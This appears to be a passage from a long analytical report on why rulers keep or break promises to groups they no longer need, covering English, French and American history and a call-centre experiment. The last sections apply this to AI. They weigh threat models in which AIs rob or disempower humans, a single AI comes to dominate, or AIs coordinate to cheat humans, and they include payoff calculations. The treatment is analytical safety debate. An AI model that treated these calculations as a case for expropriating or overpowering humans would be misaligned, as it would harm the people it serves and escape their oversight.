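The wider revolt came in 1215, after John had lost an expensive war in France. Briouze's son Giles, the bishop of Hereford, joined it. The Magna Carta Project, a group of historians studying the charter, reports that in May John offered to let his court judge Giles's claim. In June he promised, in clause 39 of Magna Carta, not to imprison, dispossess, exile or ruin a free man except by the lawful judgment of his equals or by "the law of the land". The clause names no one, but it covers most of what John had done to Briouze.

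The barons had good reason to want more than a promise from King John because, as the project's historians explain, they could not sue him with the ordinary writs, which he issued himself. Clause 61 of Magna Carta therefore allowed twenty-five barons to hear complaints against him and seize his castles if he did not put matters right within forty days. This would have made them something like the strong court in Myerson's model, able to act for a single victim. John persuaded the pope to annul the charter, and he died in 1216 during a civil war.

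Boulter writes that the barons remembered Briouze's ruin bitterly, but it was at most one cause of their revolt. Several rebels had lost property of their own. According to The Magna Carta Project, Robert FitzWalter and Fulk FitzWarin seem to have lost inherited rights or had to pay for them. Earlier kings had also dispossessed barons without a judgment. Richard I took the barony of Pleshey from Geoffrey de Say, and no general revolt followed. Briouze's case may still have been more alarming than most, because he had been the king's friend. His ruin gave barons who relied on their loyalty for protection more reason to worry than the ruin of a known enemy would have.

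### Louis XIV and his Protestant allies

In 1598 Henry IV of France ended a series of religious wars with the Edict of Nantes, which promised French Protestants, the Huguenots, the right to worship and a degree of self-government. Henry needed peace with them, but his grandson Louis XIV did not, because royal armies had broken their military power in the 1620s. After years of forcing Huguenots to convert, Louis revoked the edict in October 1685, saying it had become useless because most of them were now Catholics. He forbade the rest to leave, but an estimated 150,000 to half a million left anyway.

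Frederick William, the ruler of Brandenburg, was a Calvinist and had been an ally of France since 1679. In October 1685 Louis XIV revoked the Edict of Nantes, which had promised toleration to French Protestants. Within weeks Frederick William issued the Edict of Potsdam, which offered the refugees material and legal help and expressed his sympathy for fellow believers. In 1686 he made a secret alliance with the Holy Roman Emperor against France, and Brandenburg fought on the Emperor's side when war broke out two years later.

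But he had begun to move away from France before the revocation. He had hoped the French alliance would help him take Pomerania from Sweden, but it had not. In August 1685 he renewed his alliance with the Dutch, who were Louis's opponents. The revocation could not have influenced that decision, but the persecution of the Huguenots could have, because Louis's soldiers had been carrying it out for several years.

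Frederick William also wanted settlers. Carleton College's *The Edict of Potsdam* emphasises that the Thirty Years War had left Brandenburg poor and short of people, and puts the number of Huguenots who came at about 30,000. German History in Documents and Images' *Edict of Potsdam* gives 20,000, and notes that French Catholic settlers could not have the same help. If he had wanted only settlers, he would have had little reason to deny Catholics that help, so his religious sympathy was probably genuine. But his sympathy for Louis's victims doesn't show that he expected Louis to break his promises to Brandenburg.

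In 1682, three years before the revocation, Catholic Spain and the Catholic Emperor joined a treaty meant to stop French expansion. They distrusted Louis because he had been seizing territory, and his treatment of the Huguenots can hardly have been their reason. If the revocation damaged his reputation abroad, it probably did so mainly among Protestants, who could suspect that he did not feel bound by promises to people of their religion. That would be a partial reputation of the kind Downs and Jones describe, though it would depend on who received the promise rather than what the promise was about.

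### One colony's charter

Under a royal charter of 1691, the voters of Massachusetts could hold town meetings whenever they liked, and their assembly elected a council of 28 each year to advise the governor and serve as the upper house. In May 1774, after colonists threw a cargo of tea into Boston harbour, Parliament changed the charter without their consent. As Our American Revolution's *The Massachusetts Government Act* explains, the Crown would now choose the council, and the governor alone would appoint judges and sheriffs. Towns also needed his permission for most meetings. British ministers hoped that punishing Massachusetts would isolate it from the other colonies.

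Within Massachusetts, the change angered people who had previously taken little part in the quarrel. Journal of the American Revolution's *When Some Americans First Lost Their Constitution* (2026) notes that 95 percent of them lived outside Boston. According to Boston 1775's *Better Regulating the Government of the Province of the Massachuset's Bay* (2024), small inland towns had only lukewarmly supported Boston's merchants over import duties, but crowds there began to strengthen the militia. The farmers in these towns were also victims, since Parliament had restricted their own meetings.

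Boston 1775 reports that people in other colonies wondered whether Parliament could alter their charters as it had altered that of Massachusetts. Some were alarmed before they could have known that the charter act had passed. In late May, members of Virginia's dissolved assembly declared that closing Boston's port was "an attack made on all British America". Litvak, who studied the resolutions that Virginia's counties and towns passed that summer, finds that Parliament's measures helped to unite the colonists.

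In the 1776 Declaration of Independence, the colonists accused the king of "taking away our Charters". They also objected to Parliament's reorganisation of Quebec, which they called "an example and fit instrument for introducing the same absolute rule into these Colonies". They were openly judging how a government would treat them by how it had treated others, though they were already at war and wanted to justify it.

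Virginians reacted strongly even though they had no charter like Massachusetts's to lose and the Crown already appointed their council. If people had cared only about breaches that could happen to them in the same form, Connecticut and Rhode Island, where voters elected even the governor, should have been the most alarmed and Virginia among the least. Virginians had their own quarrels with Britain over taxes and western land, and they may have seen the attack on Massachusetts as an attempt to settle those quarrels by force.

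The colonies were also organised. From 1773 their assemblies set up committees to exchange news, and Our American Revolution's *Reaction to Virginia's Committees of Correspondence* quotes the Connecticut minister Ezra Stiles, who predicted that they would lead to a general congress. The congress met in September 1774 and agreed to boycott British goods. Local committees would publish the names of people who broke the boycott, and participating colonies would stop trading with any colony that refused to join, much as the Hansa towns had excluded Bremen. British exports to the colonies fell by more than 90 percent in 1775, though war also began that April. By 1783 Britain had lost all thirteen colonies.

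### Whig towns and their Tory neighbours

English towns also had royal charters that let them govern themselves. The mayor and aldermen often strongly influenced who represented the town in Parliament. According to British History Online's *The City of Leicester*, this is why governments remodelled Leicester's corporation five times in the 29 years after 1660.

Between 1679 and 1681 the Whig party tried to bar Charles II's Catholic brother James from the succession, and the Tories defended him. Charles then used lawsuits, or the threat of them, to recall the charters of towns where the Whigs were strong. London lost its case in 1683. Beverley in Yorkshire agreed to give up its charter in 1684, shortly after a visit from the Lord Chief Justice, according to British History Online's history of the town, *The seventeenth century*. The replacement charters usually put Tories in charge. Pickavance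 (1976), in *The English boroughs and the King's government*, describes the result as a total transfer of power from Whigs to Tories.

Charles governed without Parliament for the last four years of his life, so he did not need the Whigs. There is little sign that the Tories trusted him less. Many of them had asked for the new charters, and they gained offices that Whigs had held, just as the spared group in Weingast's game gains a share of what the ruler takes. They also thought the Whigs deserved this treatment, especially after the discovery in 1683 of a plot to murder Charles and James. When James became king in 1685, his first Parliament was overwhelmingly Tory and voted him a generous income.

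James wanted to repeal the laws against Catholics, but the Tories would not help him. In 1687 he began to remove them from town offices, often using a power of dismissal that the Crown had written into the new charters. He also expelled the fellows of an Oxford college who refused to elect his candidate as their president, and put seven bishops on trial. In June 1688 two prominent Tories, the Earl of Danby and the Bishop of London, joined five other men in inviting the Dutch leader William of Orange to intervene. They wrote that people were dissatisfied over "their religion, liberties and properties". In October, as William prepared to sail, James gave the towns back their old charters, but by the end of the year he had fled to France.

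The charters were only part of the reason for James's fall. His wife had given birth to a son that June, which raised the prospect of a line of Catholic kings. Huguenot refugees had brought stories of what a Catholic king might do, and William came with an army. But the Tories did change sides after attacks on their own offices, university and church, having accepted similar attacks on Whigs for years.

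Charles II kept faith with the Tories until he died, so they may have been right to trust him. Their mistake was about the power they had helped to create, which passed to James II, who wanted to use it for different ends. Even a bystander who is sure that the present ruler will spare him may therefore have reason to object when others are cheated, because the next ruler might not spare him.

The Crown interfered with charters in both Massachusetts and England, but people who had kept their own rights responded very differently in the two cases. English Tories could take over the offices of Whigs in their own towns, whereas no Virginian gained a seat on the Massachusetts council. Virginians also thought Parliament might treat them as it treated other colonists, while Tories believed their loyalty set them apart from the Whigs.

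These cases can't show how often a breach alarms others, partly because historians of a revolt look for the injustices that came before it. A king who ruined a baron and then reigned in peace attracts less attention.

### Dismissals in a call centre

In *Measuring the Indirect Effects of Adverse Employer Behaviour on Worker Productivity*, Heinz, Jeworrek and colleagues (2020) report an experiment in which they ran a call centre in Germany, dismissed some of the staff and recorded how hard the others worked. Their working-paper version, *Measuring Indirect Effects of Unfair Employer Behavior on Worker Productivity* (2017), gives a fuller account.

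Researchers hired 195 people to do a telephone survey in two shifts of three and a half hours, a week apart. The pay was 40 euros a shift, about a third above the minimum wage. In one group everybody worked both shifts. In the other two groups the researchers picked about a fifth of the workers at random and told them, two days before the second shift, not to come. The remaining workers in both groups learned from a note on their desks that there were fewer staff, but only one group also learned that the employer had dismissed colleagues at random to save money.

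| What workers learned before the second shift | Workers measured | Calls, first shift | Calls, second shift | Minutes on the phone, first shift | Minutes on the phone, second shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change in staff | 45 | 87.4 | 80.9 | 84.8 | 72.4 |
| Fewer staff | 56 | 88.9 | 82.2 | 91.8 | 77.0 |
| Fewer staff, because of random dismissals to save money | 61 | 92.3 | 75.3 | 91.0 | 65.4 |

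All three groups did less in the second shift, but those who knew about the dismissals cut back most. Heinz and colleagues estimate that knowing about them reduced both calls and time on the phone by about 12 percent. The workers who knew started about 8 minutes later than the others and stopped about 12 minutes earlier. They also persuaded only 15.3 percent of the people who answered to give an interview, compared with 20.4 percent in the group that knew only that there were fewer staff.

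The size of the effect is uncertain. The main estimate is a fall of 10.3 calls, with a 95 percent confidence interval from less than 1 to about 20. The workers who later heard about the dismissals had made slightly more calls than the others in the first shift. Adjusting for this difference reduces the estimate to 9.3 calls, which is no longer statistically significant at the 5 percent level.

The dismissed workers were what this report calls dispensable counterparts. The employer had promised them a second shift and saved money by breaking that promise, but it had kept its word to everyone else.

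A 12 percent fall in effort would not deter every employer. Suppose a firm dismisses 20 of its 100 workers because it no longer needs what they produce. It saves 20 wages, but if the other 80 each do 12 percent less, it loses the work of 9.6 people. The firm loses more than it saves only if each remaining worker's normal output is worth more than about 2.1 times his wage.

### Why the others worked less

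In an ordinary firm, someone who sees a colleague dismissed may fear for his own job. The researchers designed the experiment to rule out this fear. They paid the workers at the start of each shift and told them repeatedly that there would be no more work after the second. In a later survey, 94 percent of respondents said they had believed this. So these workers had little reason to care whether the employer would keep its promises in future. They also had no organisation that could oblige them to respond.

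Heinz and colleagues think the workers who knew about the dismissals worked less because they considered them unfair. In the surveys, these workers rated the managers' competence as highly as the other groups did. They were also as happy with their own treatment, but they gave the managers a lower score for how they had treated colleagues, 8.7 out of 10 compared with 9.3. That difference is small and only weakly significant, and about a quarter of the workers did not answer. In the published article, Heinz and colleagues call their evidence on the cause "suggestive".

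The researchers also asked 43 human resources managers to predict the results and paid them for accuracy. The managers expected an average of 74.5 calls from the workers who knew about the dismissals, and the actual figure was 75.3. After learning the results, 77 percent of them chose unfairness as the most likely explanation.

Not every wrong to a colleague has this effect. In an earlier field experiment that Heinz and colleagues discuss, Alain Cohn and others cut the pay of one member of each two-person team from 12 to 9 euros, and the other member worked as hard as before. The workers who kept their full pay may not have thought the cut was unfair, but the researchers did not ask them.

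A laboratory experiment with 400 students gives better evidence that the employer's choice matters. In Drzensky and Heinz's *The Hidden Costs of Downsizing* (2016), some students worked for another student who could gain by dismissing one of them. When the employer dismissed someone, the others' performance fell by 43 percent. Their summary for LSE Business Review, *The hidden cost of downsizing* (2017), reports that the fall disappeared when chance decided the dismissal. The fall was largest among those who thought the employer was trying to profit at the workers' expense. Lenders similarly distinguish between choice and bad luck when they excuse a default after a failed harvest.

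Such a reaction can protect a worker only if the employer expects it. Drzensky and Heinz found that employers' differing beliefs about how workers would react largely explained why some dismissed a worker and others did not.

### Subjects who cannot leave

The call-centre workers risked nothing by doing less, because they already had their pay, could set their own pace and would never see the employer again. A baron who rebelled against King John could lose his lands and his life. The experiment therefore shows that people will punish a wrong to somebody else when they risk nothing by it, but it is weak evidence of whether they would join a revolt. In Cason and Mui's experiments, where resistance was costly, most of the players who were spared did not resist.

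The result applies better to work a ruler can't easily supervise. An official can delay an order he dislikes, and a taxpayer can understate his harvest. If enough people do this, the ruler may lose a lot without facing open resistance, though the person he cheated gets nothing back.

People's reactions also depend on how they interpret the breach. Heinz and colleagues asked 212 students to rate the fairness of various dismissals from 1 to 10. Random dismissals to save money scored 2.7, but dismissals of mostly the least productive workers scored 5.0. A ruler who can make his victims seem to deserve their treatment, as Charles II could with the Whigs, may provoke little resentment. John tried to do the same in his letter about Briouze.

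Subjects and real employees also have a reason to react that the experiment removed, because they will have to deal with the same ruler or employer again. *Health Effects of Downsizing Survival* (2025) finds that Austrian workers who kept their jobs in mass layoffs suffered lasting damage to their health, which the study attributes to fear for their own jobs. An employee who fears his employer can look for work elsewhere, but the Huguenots could escape Louis only by breaking the law, and men caught trying could be sent to row in the galleys. People who can't leave may resist because they fear being next, but they may also try harder to please the ruler.

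## Would AIs keep promises to humans they no longer need

John's barons and Louis's Huguenots had something their kings could use, such as taxes, soldiers or skilled work. Humans may one day have less to offer AIs. If AIs came to do all useful work better and more cheaply than people, humans would live on what they own, and AIs would have to pay them rent on land, interest on bonds and dividends on shares. Each payment would keep a promise to someone whose future cooperation is worth nothing to the payer. If AIs also had the power to stop paying, humans would be safe only if each AI had reason to worry about how other AIs would react.

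Nobody can yet test whether AIs would keep promises to humans they no longer need, so writers argue from incentives and history. When they write that an AI would fear for its property, they need to assume only that it expects a loss and acts to avoid it, not that it has feelings.

### Humans as retirees

In *Prefer Law to Values* (2009), a post on his blog Overcoming Bias, the economist Robin Hanson compared humans whom AIs no longer need to retirees. Someone choosing a country to retire to wants low prices and safety from theft, and needn't care much whether the locals share his values. Hanson argued that if robots keep the peace with humans by the same law they use among themselves, humans could live comfortably on their savings when they have no skills left to sell.

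Hanson did not explain why robots that needed law among themselves would go on applying it to humans. Guive Assadi, who works for a company that sells training environments to AI developers, offers a reason in *The case for AI property rights*. Assadi proposes that AIs should be able to earn wages, own things and make contracts. An AI that owned things would depend on others to respect its property. If a group of AIs took everything that humans own, every AI would have to consider whether it might be next, and Assadi thinks this would deter AIs from taking human property.

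Assadi's example is Alaska, where he estimates that non-federal property is worth about a trillion dollars. The other 49 states could amend the Constitution to strip Alaskans of their rights, and would easily win a war against them. He thinks the main reason they don't is that all Americans would then doubt the security of their own property, and would work and invest less.

In *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights*, an interview for his podcast AXRP, Daniel Filan objects that other Americans are in much the same position as Alaskans. An AI that does valuable work would have less in common with a human who does none. Assadi agrees that Alaska is only a thought experiment. His evidence is the Bolsheviks' seizure of Russian industry and farm produce between 1918 and 1921, after which, he says, industrial output fell by 80 percent and the grain harvest by 40 percent. But Russia was also fighting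 a civil war, and the Bolsheviks took property from almost everyone, so the collapse is weak evidence of what happens when a government takes property from only one group.

### If humans still have something to sell

Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, also want AIs to have the right to own property and make contracts, but for a different reason. They think AIs may go on needing humans. In their model, humans and AIs can either attack each other or trade. A side that attacks a peaceful opponent gains 5,000 but ends the relationship. A trade gains each side only 3, but the two sides can trade again. After 1,667 trades, each side has gained more than it would have by attacking.

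This calculation leaves out discounting. Salib and Goldstein say that including it would simply mean more trades were necessary, but that is true only if the trades come quickly enough. With a yearly discount factor of 0.9 and one trade a year, all future trades have a present value of 30, even if they never end. The two sides would have to trade at least 176 times a year for peace to be worth more than 5,000. As in Adam Smith's comparison of dealers with nations, frequent small bargains give each side much more reason to keep a promise than rare ones do.

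Humans might have something to trade even if AIs were better at every task. Salib and Goldstein give the example of a lawyer who bills 1,000 dollars an hour. She could do her own taxes in half an hour, but she pays an accountant 300 dollars because that half-hour is worth 500 to her. Similarly, an AI short of computer chips might pay humans to look after its servers so it could save the chips for more valuable work. But if the AI were short of energy, which humans also need, it would do better to take the energy and leave the humans without any. Salib and Goldstein accept that their proposal would not protect humans who had nothing to offer.

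Their argument therefore covers humans whom AIs still need, and it resembles Hume's example of farmers who expect to help each other every year. Assadi's argument covers humans whom AIs no longer need, and it depends entirely on third parties.

### The useful and the useless

Filan's main objection is that AIs could distinguish between those who do useful work and those who do none. Suppose there are three kinds of AI, A, B and C, in order of increasing strength. All of them contribute something to the economy, and humans contribute nothing. If the AIs agree to rob only those who contribute nothing, the A AIs seem to have no reason to fear being robbed themselves.

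Assadi replies that the A AIs won't be useful for ever. Newer AIs will eventually do their work better, and the A AIs will then own property and contribute nothing, as the humans did. By helping rob the humans, they would help establish a rule that later AIs could apply to them. Assadi also asks why, if developers could keep upgrading old AIs so that they never became obsolete, developers couldn't upgrade humans too. Filan thinks AIs would be easier to upgrade, because developers can design them for it.

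An A AI that expects to become obsolete gains by sparing humans only if later AIs will treat it better as a result. If later AIs consider only what they can take at the time, as leaders do in Press's account of crises, the A AI will lose its property however it behaved, so it might as well take its share of the humans' property first. Later AIs have reason to spare those who spared others only if still later AIs will hold them to the same rule.

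Suppose an AI would gain 10 by robbing those who are obsolete, and will have savings of 30 when it becomes obsolete itself. A stronger successor, if one appears, would take those savings only if the AI had robbed others. The AI therefore does better by holding back if it thinks the chance of a successor is more than one third. An AI that is sure it will never have a successor has no reason to hold back. If everyone knew which generation of AIs would be the last, that generation would rob its predecessors however they had behaved. As in the chain-store puzzle, the generation before it would then have no reason to hold back either, and so on back to the first AIs, which would rob the humans.

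Filan suggests that AIs might one day be as good as physics allows. Assadi answers that fashions and ways of organising companies would still change, so even an AI that designed perfect engines could end up without work. He admits this is speculative, but his argument can hold even if progress stops, as long as AIs never become confident that it has.

People are already in something like the A AIs' position, since many expect AIs to surpass them. Filan points out that people still kill pigs and don't seem to worry that AIs might follow their example. He believes people who work on AI risk are more often vegetarian than others, but that most are not. Assadi replies that most people have never thought about the matter, whereas AIs could hardly avoid it, and that animals don't respect one another's lives either. People may also doubt that what they eat will affect how an AI behaves decades later.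 One AI among millions could likewise doubt that its own behavior contributes to a norm.

### A line between humans and AIs

Nate Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky expect superhuman AI to kill everyone if anyone builds it with present methods. In *Won't AIs need the rule of law?*, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they argue that AIs could keep property secure among themselves and still take everything from humans. An AI that saw another do this would not think it a thief, they write, just as a person would not think a man a thief for taking eggs from a hen in his barn. AIs could betray humans but not one another "without any tension or contradiction". They compare a world in which powerless humans own nearly everything to a city whose laws give most of the property to mice, an arrangement nobody would expect to last.

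A commenter on the LessWrong essay *The Problem* gave the example of slave societies, where enslavers kept property secure among themselves while denying it to the people they enslaved. In the American South, planters borrowed against land and human beings, and lenders trusted the courts to enforce the loans. This is strong evidence that property can be safe for some people without being safe for everyone.

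Free Black Southerners were less secure than white planters. They could own property in most slave states, but in 1859 Arkansas ordered its free Black residents to leave or face enslavement. White planters had no reason to think they would be next. Whether a weaker AI would be alarmed by the robbery of humans depends on whether its own position is more like that of a white planter or a free Black family in Arkansas.

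In the example of the king who cheats only foreigners, his default on foreign bankers lowered a merchant's trust in him by 30 percentage points multiplied by the probability the merchant gave to being in the same group as the bankers. Suppose a weaker AI has the same beliefs about a stronger one that has just robbed the humans. If the weaker AI is certain that the stronger one distinguishes between humans and AIs, it loses no trust. If it thinks there is a 25 percent chance that the stronger AI instead distinguishes between useful and useless parties, and it expects to become useless, its trust falls by 7.5 points.

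Soares and Yudkowsky's line between AIs and humans is therefore more dangerous to humans than Filan's line between useful and useless. Every AI that will become obsolete can expect to cross Filan's line, but an AI can't turn into a human. A group of AIs that wanted to rob humans without alarming other AIs would have good reason to convince them that it treats AIs and humans differently, for example by first guaranteeing generous pensions to obsolete AIs.

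Assadi doubts that AIs would divide the world into humans and AIs. He argues that most groups that could fight each other don't, and that alliances might well include both humans and AIs. He thinks humans would make the division more likely if they denied AIs all rights, because that would give AIs a shared grievance. Some cases would also be hard to classify. Filan would count a digital copy of a human brain as human, though it would run on a computer as an AI does. The more such cases there are, the less sure an AI can be that a rule against humans will never apply to it.

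Soares and Yudkowsky also note that humans give animals few legal rights and never respected the property of the dodo. Assadi, following the researcher Katja Grace, answers that people don't trade with ants because they can't communicate with them. If they could, they might pay ants to clean the insides of pipes. Humans can communicate with AIs, and Assadi thinks a large difference in ability doesn't prevent trade between parties who share a legal system. For example, Amazon is far more sophisticated than a man who sells ice cream on a beach, but it doesn't seize his stock. This comparison offers humans limited reassurance, because the ice-cream seller can call on police and courts that are stronger than Amazon, while humans among AIs would have to rely on courts that AIs controlled.

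### Cherokees, Tasmanians and British investors

Assadi also discusses peoples who lost nearly everything to a stronger society. Under Thomas Jefferson's policy, the United States pressed Native American tribes to farm more intensively and give up most of their land, after which they could keep the rest. Many Cherokees complied. Andrew Jackson's government then set aside their treaties, and in 1838 the army drove most of the tribe from its land. Assadi argues that this was a mistake even on selfish grounds, because other tribes became less willing to negotiate and the wars against them became more costly.

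If he is right, breaking a promise to the Cherokees damaged the government's reputation with other Native Americans, who had good reason to expect the same treatment. British investors, however, lent heavily to American states during the 1830s, while the removals were going on. They largely stopped in the early 1840s, when several states defaulted on their bonds. The reaction to the Cherokees' treatment seems not to have spread beyond Native Americans, which is what Soares and Yudkowsky would predict.

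Filan asks who could have stopped Jackson, since he was president. Assadi attributes the policy to racism and to the government's failure to control settlers. Assadi thinks AIs would be more rational, but his argument does not apply to AIs that simply want humans gone.

Assadi regards the British colonisation of Tasmania as the clearest case of a group serving its own interests by taking everything. The colonists had vastly better technology, shared no legal system with the Aboriginal Tasmanians, and found no central authority to negotiate with. He concludes that humans would be in most danger if a distinct and very powerful society of AIs appeared suddenly, and safer if many kinds of AI developed gradually and acquired property under human law while they still needed to work with people.

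### What the stronger AIs would lose

Alarm among the weaker AIs would protect humans only if the stronger AIs needed the weaker ones. Filan imagines that the strongest AIs do 60 percent of the work and will never become obsolete, while weaker AIs do the other 40 percent. Assadi thinks the weaker AIs might respond to humans being robbed with something like a general strike, or at least refuse to work for the same wages.

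A strike by AIs would be like a guild's boycott. Each AI would give up wages it could earn by continuing to work, so somebody would have to organise the strike and punish those who broke it. An AI that asked for higher wages because it expected to lose its savings would be acting in its own interest, like a worker who privately decides to leave. Humans would depend on one of these two responses because they are in a worse position than the hundredth merchant in Greif's model, whose departure at least cost the ruler a little.

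Suppose the weaker AIs work for the stronger ones and earn 40 a year in total, and the stronger AIs could gain 10 a year by taking all human property. The weaker AIs save their wages to spend when they are obsolete. If they come to expect a 1 percent chance each year that someone will seize their savings, wages saved for 20 years have an 82 percent chance of surviving. Their yearly wages would have to rise by 22 percent, or about 8.9 in total, for them to expect as much in retirement as before. The next table gives the total rise in yearly wages for other cases.

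| Yearly chance that someone seizes their savings | Savings kept for 5 years | Savings kept for 20 years | Savings kept for 50 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 1.0 | 4.2 | 11.4 |
| 1% | 2.1 | 8.9 | 26.1 |
| 2% | 4.3 | 19.9 | 69.8 |

The stronger AIs are better off robbing the humans whenever the figure is below 10. Humans are therefore safest among AIs that save for a long time, for whom even a small yearly risk adds up. Assadi argues that even an AI that wanted only paperclips would have reason to work, invest and respect property. But if it spent each day's wages on paperclips, it would have few savings to worry about and would ask for little extra pay.

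Taking some human property might be profitable for the stronger AIs even if taking all of it would not be. If they took a tenth, they would gain 1 a year. If this led weaker AIs to expect a yearly risk of only 0.1 percent, those that saved for 20 years would want 0.8 more in wages. The weaker AIs might not regard the taking as theft if the stronger AIs called it a tax. Assadi accepts that partial expropriation can be rational, and he thinks Jefferson's policy was. He also expects some people to lose property in future wars and revolutions.

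The calculation also assumes that the weaker AIs can refuse to work. Filan points out that the stronger AIs could kill them and run more copies of themselves on their computers. Americans who conquered Alaska could not fill it with copies of themselves, so conquest may tempt AIs more than it tempts people. Assadi answers that computers are easier to destroy than land, so AIs about to lose everything could destroy the computers the attackers wanted. He adds that small, cheap AIs may always be best for simple tasks, in which case the stronger AIs would end up having to replace the ones they killed with similar ones. Filan expects owners to protect valuable computers better. Both treat this as an open question.

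The stronger AIs could also offer the weaker ones a share of what they took from humans. Most of the spared players in Cason and Mui's experiments stood aside when they got a share. Weaker AIs would be freer to react than those players, because they could save less or ask for more pay without joining a revolt. But a share of the humans' land might satisfy them, especially if they believed they would always be on the receiving side. England's Tories believed something similar when they took over the Whigs' town offices.

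### When the first theft leads to others

Assadi's argument requires many AIs, so that each has others whose reactions matter to it. Filan points out that having many AIs also creates a danger. Each might have a small chance, say 0.5 percent, of robbing humans even though it was unwise, and once one had done so, the others would have less reason to hold back. If these chances were independent, the chance that at least one AI robbed humans would be 39 percent with 100 AIs and 92 percent with 500.

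Assadi finds this somewhat concerning. He suggests that AIs might police one another, since a theft from humans would threaten the system they all relied on. They would have to make a sacrifice over an offence that had not harmed them, much as a guild required of its members. The weaker AIs would have the most reason to help, but they would be the least able to stop a strong offender.

Humans would be safer if AIs lost money when someone robbed humans. Salib and Goldstein quote the historian Pieter Emmer on the Portuguese Inquisition, which seized the assets of merchants it suspected of secretly practising Judaism. Foreign merchants became reluctant to deal with any Portuguese merchant because they could not recover a loan once the Inquisition had imprisoned the borrower. This gave them reason to be wary even if they did not fear being targeted themselves. Similarly, AIs that had lent money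 to humans, or owned shares in the same companies, would have reason to object to a theft even if they were sure that they would never be robbed. The thieves could try to remove that reason by paying the AIs in full and cancelling only what belonged to humans.

### AIs that can inspect one another

Soares and Yudkowsky also doubt that AIs would have to judge one another by past conduct. An AI might be able to examine another's mind and check whether it would steal from other AIs. AIs might redesign themselves to make such checks easier, or two AIs might build a third that both trusted to act for them. Humans could not take part because they could not tell a trustworthy design from one that would cheat them.

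Inspection would weaken Assadi's argument even if it revealed bad intentions. Suppose a weaker AI examines a stronger one and finds that it would rob any AI that became useless. The weaker AI would have good reason to worry, but it would worry just as much if the stronger AI had always treated humans well, so leaving humans alone would no longer reassure anyone.

Assadi replies that neural networks, which present AIs are built on, are opaque even to themselves. AIs might together design what he calls a treaty bot, an AI that would enforce their agreement, but one party could hide a flaw in it that the other failed to find. He expects AIs to coordinate better than people do, but still to predict one another's conduct partly from their past behavior. His reply is most convincing for AIs of unequal ability. A weaker AI would probably find it hardest to examine a stronger one, and the weaker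 AIs' distrust is supposed to protect humans.

### An AI that needs nobody

All of these protections disappear if one AI can do everything it needs by itself. In the condition g ≤ s × V, the value of its other dealings would be zero, so it would have nothing to lose by breaking a promise. It would be like the man in Hobbes's example who seizes a kingdom, if he could hold it without anyone's help. Soares and Yudkowsky think it plausible that a single AI will dominate the world, though they call this hard to predict. Several AIs could produce the same result if they built a single successor to act for them all.

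Assadi agrees that property rights would not help in that case, but thinks the case is unlikely because AIs acquire abilities unevenly. Computers surpassed people at arithmetic in the 1950s, and when Assadi wrote, the best AIs could solve hard programming problems but had trouble booking flights. He therefore expects AIs and humans to work together for a long time, during which AIs become used to human property law.

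The main threat to this expectation is that AIs might rapidly improve themselves. Assadi uses a model by Tom Davidson and Daniel Eth in which the outcome depends on r, the number of times the efficiency of AI software doubles each time cumulative research effort doubles. Progress speeds up if r is above 1 and slows down if it is below 1. Assadi thinks there is about an even chance that r has recently been above 1, based on estimates he calls extremely noisy. But past research also benefited from a growing supply of chips and data. AIs that improved themselves very quickly would have to use the chips they already had and produce their own data, so he puts the chance of such rapid self-improvement at only 5 to 10 percent.

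He gives Filan a similar figure, 5 to 10 percent, for the chance that humans become extinct or enslaved even if AIs have property rights, and says the chance may be twice as high if AIs lack them. These are one writer's guesses. Much of the remaining danger he sees comes from a single AI, or a closely coordinated group, that quickly outgrows the rest of the economy. Weaker AIs would then be no safer than humans, because they couldn't withhold anything the dominant AI or group needed.

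## Whether AI agents can carry a reputation, and how they now behave

Assadi expects AIs to leave human property alone because of what other AIs would conclude from a theft. Those other AIs would have to know whom to distrust. Everyone who hears of a king's default knows whose word to doubt, but this is less clear when an AI agent breaks a promise. An AI agent is a program that uses a language model to send emails, make payments and take other actions by itself. A developer trains the model, which consists of billions of numbers called weights. Firms then run copies of it, sometimes many at once, and give each copy its own instructions.

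### What a reputation would attach to

Suppose an AI agent that buys parts for a manufacturer promises a supplier a bonus and then withholds it. The supplier could blame the copy of the model that made the promise, the model version, the developer that trained it, or the manufacturer that instructed the agent. Blaming the copy achieves little, because it may stop running once the order is complete.

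The model version is a better candidate for carrying a reputation, since all its copies have the same weights. If something in the weights led one copy to break its promise, every other copy has the same fault, whereas one merchant's cheating reveals little about other merchants. But if the manufacturer's instructions were the cause, a copy that works for another firm may be reliable.

Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that a version is unreliable and, independently, a 10 percent chance that a firm gives its agents bad instructions. An agent breaks half its promises if it has either problem, and none otherwise. Onlookers hear that one agent has broken a promise, but not why.

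| Agent they deal with next | Chance it breaks its promise, before the news | After the news |
|---|---|---|
| Same version, same firm | 9.5% | 50% |
| Same version, different firm | 9.5% | 29% |
| Different version, same firm | 9.5% | 29% |
| Different version, different firm | 9.5% | 9.5% |

In the second row, people who have never dealt with a copy now consider it three times as likely to cheat as before, even though it has done nothing wrong. The same is true of every other copy of that version, so one breach could cause a very large reputation spillover.

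The copy that breaks the promise may have no reason to care about the harm to its developer. Suppose it can save the manufacturer 100 by withholding the supplier's bonus, but the news would make 1,000 other customers each pay the developer 1 less. If its instructions are to maximise the manufacturer's profit, it will ignore the developer's loss of 1,000, much as Brewster's governments ignore damage that will fall on their successors. The developer does have a reason to care, and can train the model to keep its promises. The supplier is then protected by the developer's concern for its own reputation, even if the AI has no such concern.

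Developers also replace their models quickly. Andon Labs, a San Francisco company that tests AI agents, published results for at least six of Anthropic's Claude models between February and July 2026. Onlookers must guess how much their knowledge of one version applies to the next, since retraining may or may not have removed a fault. Amador and Phelan's lenders face a similar problem because a government's type can change without their seeing it.

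### Agents that can change their names

In *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (2001), Eric Friedman and Paul Resnick modeled people on the internet who could change names freely. Players meet at random, and each can gain by cheating the other. They can see what a player has done under his present name, but a cheat can return under a new name and look like a newcomer. If everyone treats newcomers well, he can do this repeatedly. Established players therefore have to treat newcomers badly until they have earned better treatment, which Friedman and Resnick call paying dues. They proved that no other arrangement could produce substantially more cooperation.

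Suppose an agent normally earns 30 a period, can gain 100 by cheating, and has a discount factor of 0.9. If newcomers earn nothing for their first four periods, cheating and then taking a new name costs the agent 93 in present value, so it cheats. If they earn nothing for five periods, the cost rises to 111 and the agent doesn't cheat, but honest newcomers also go without income for those five periods. A fee of 112 for a new name, payable in the next period, would also deter cheating, but honest newcomers would have to pay it too.

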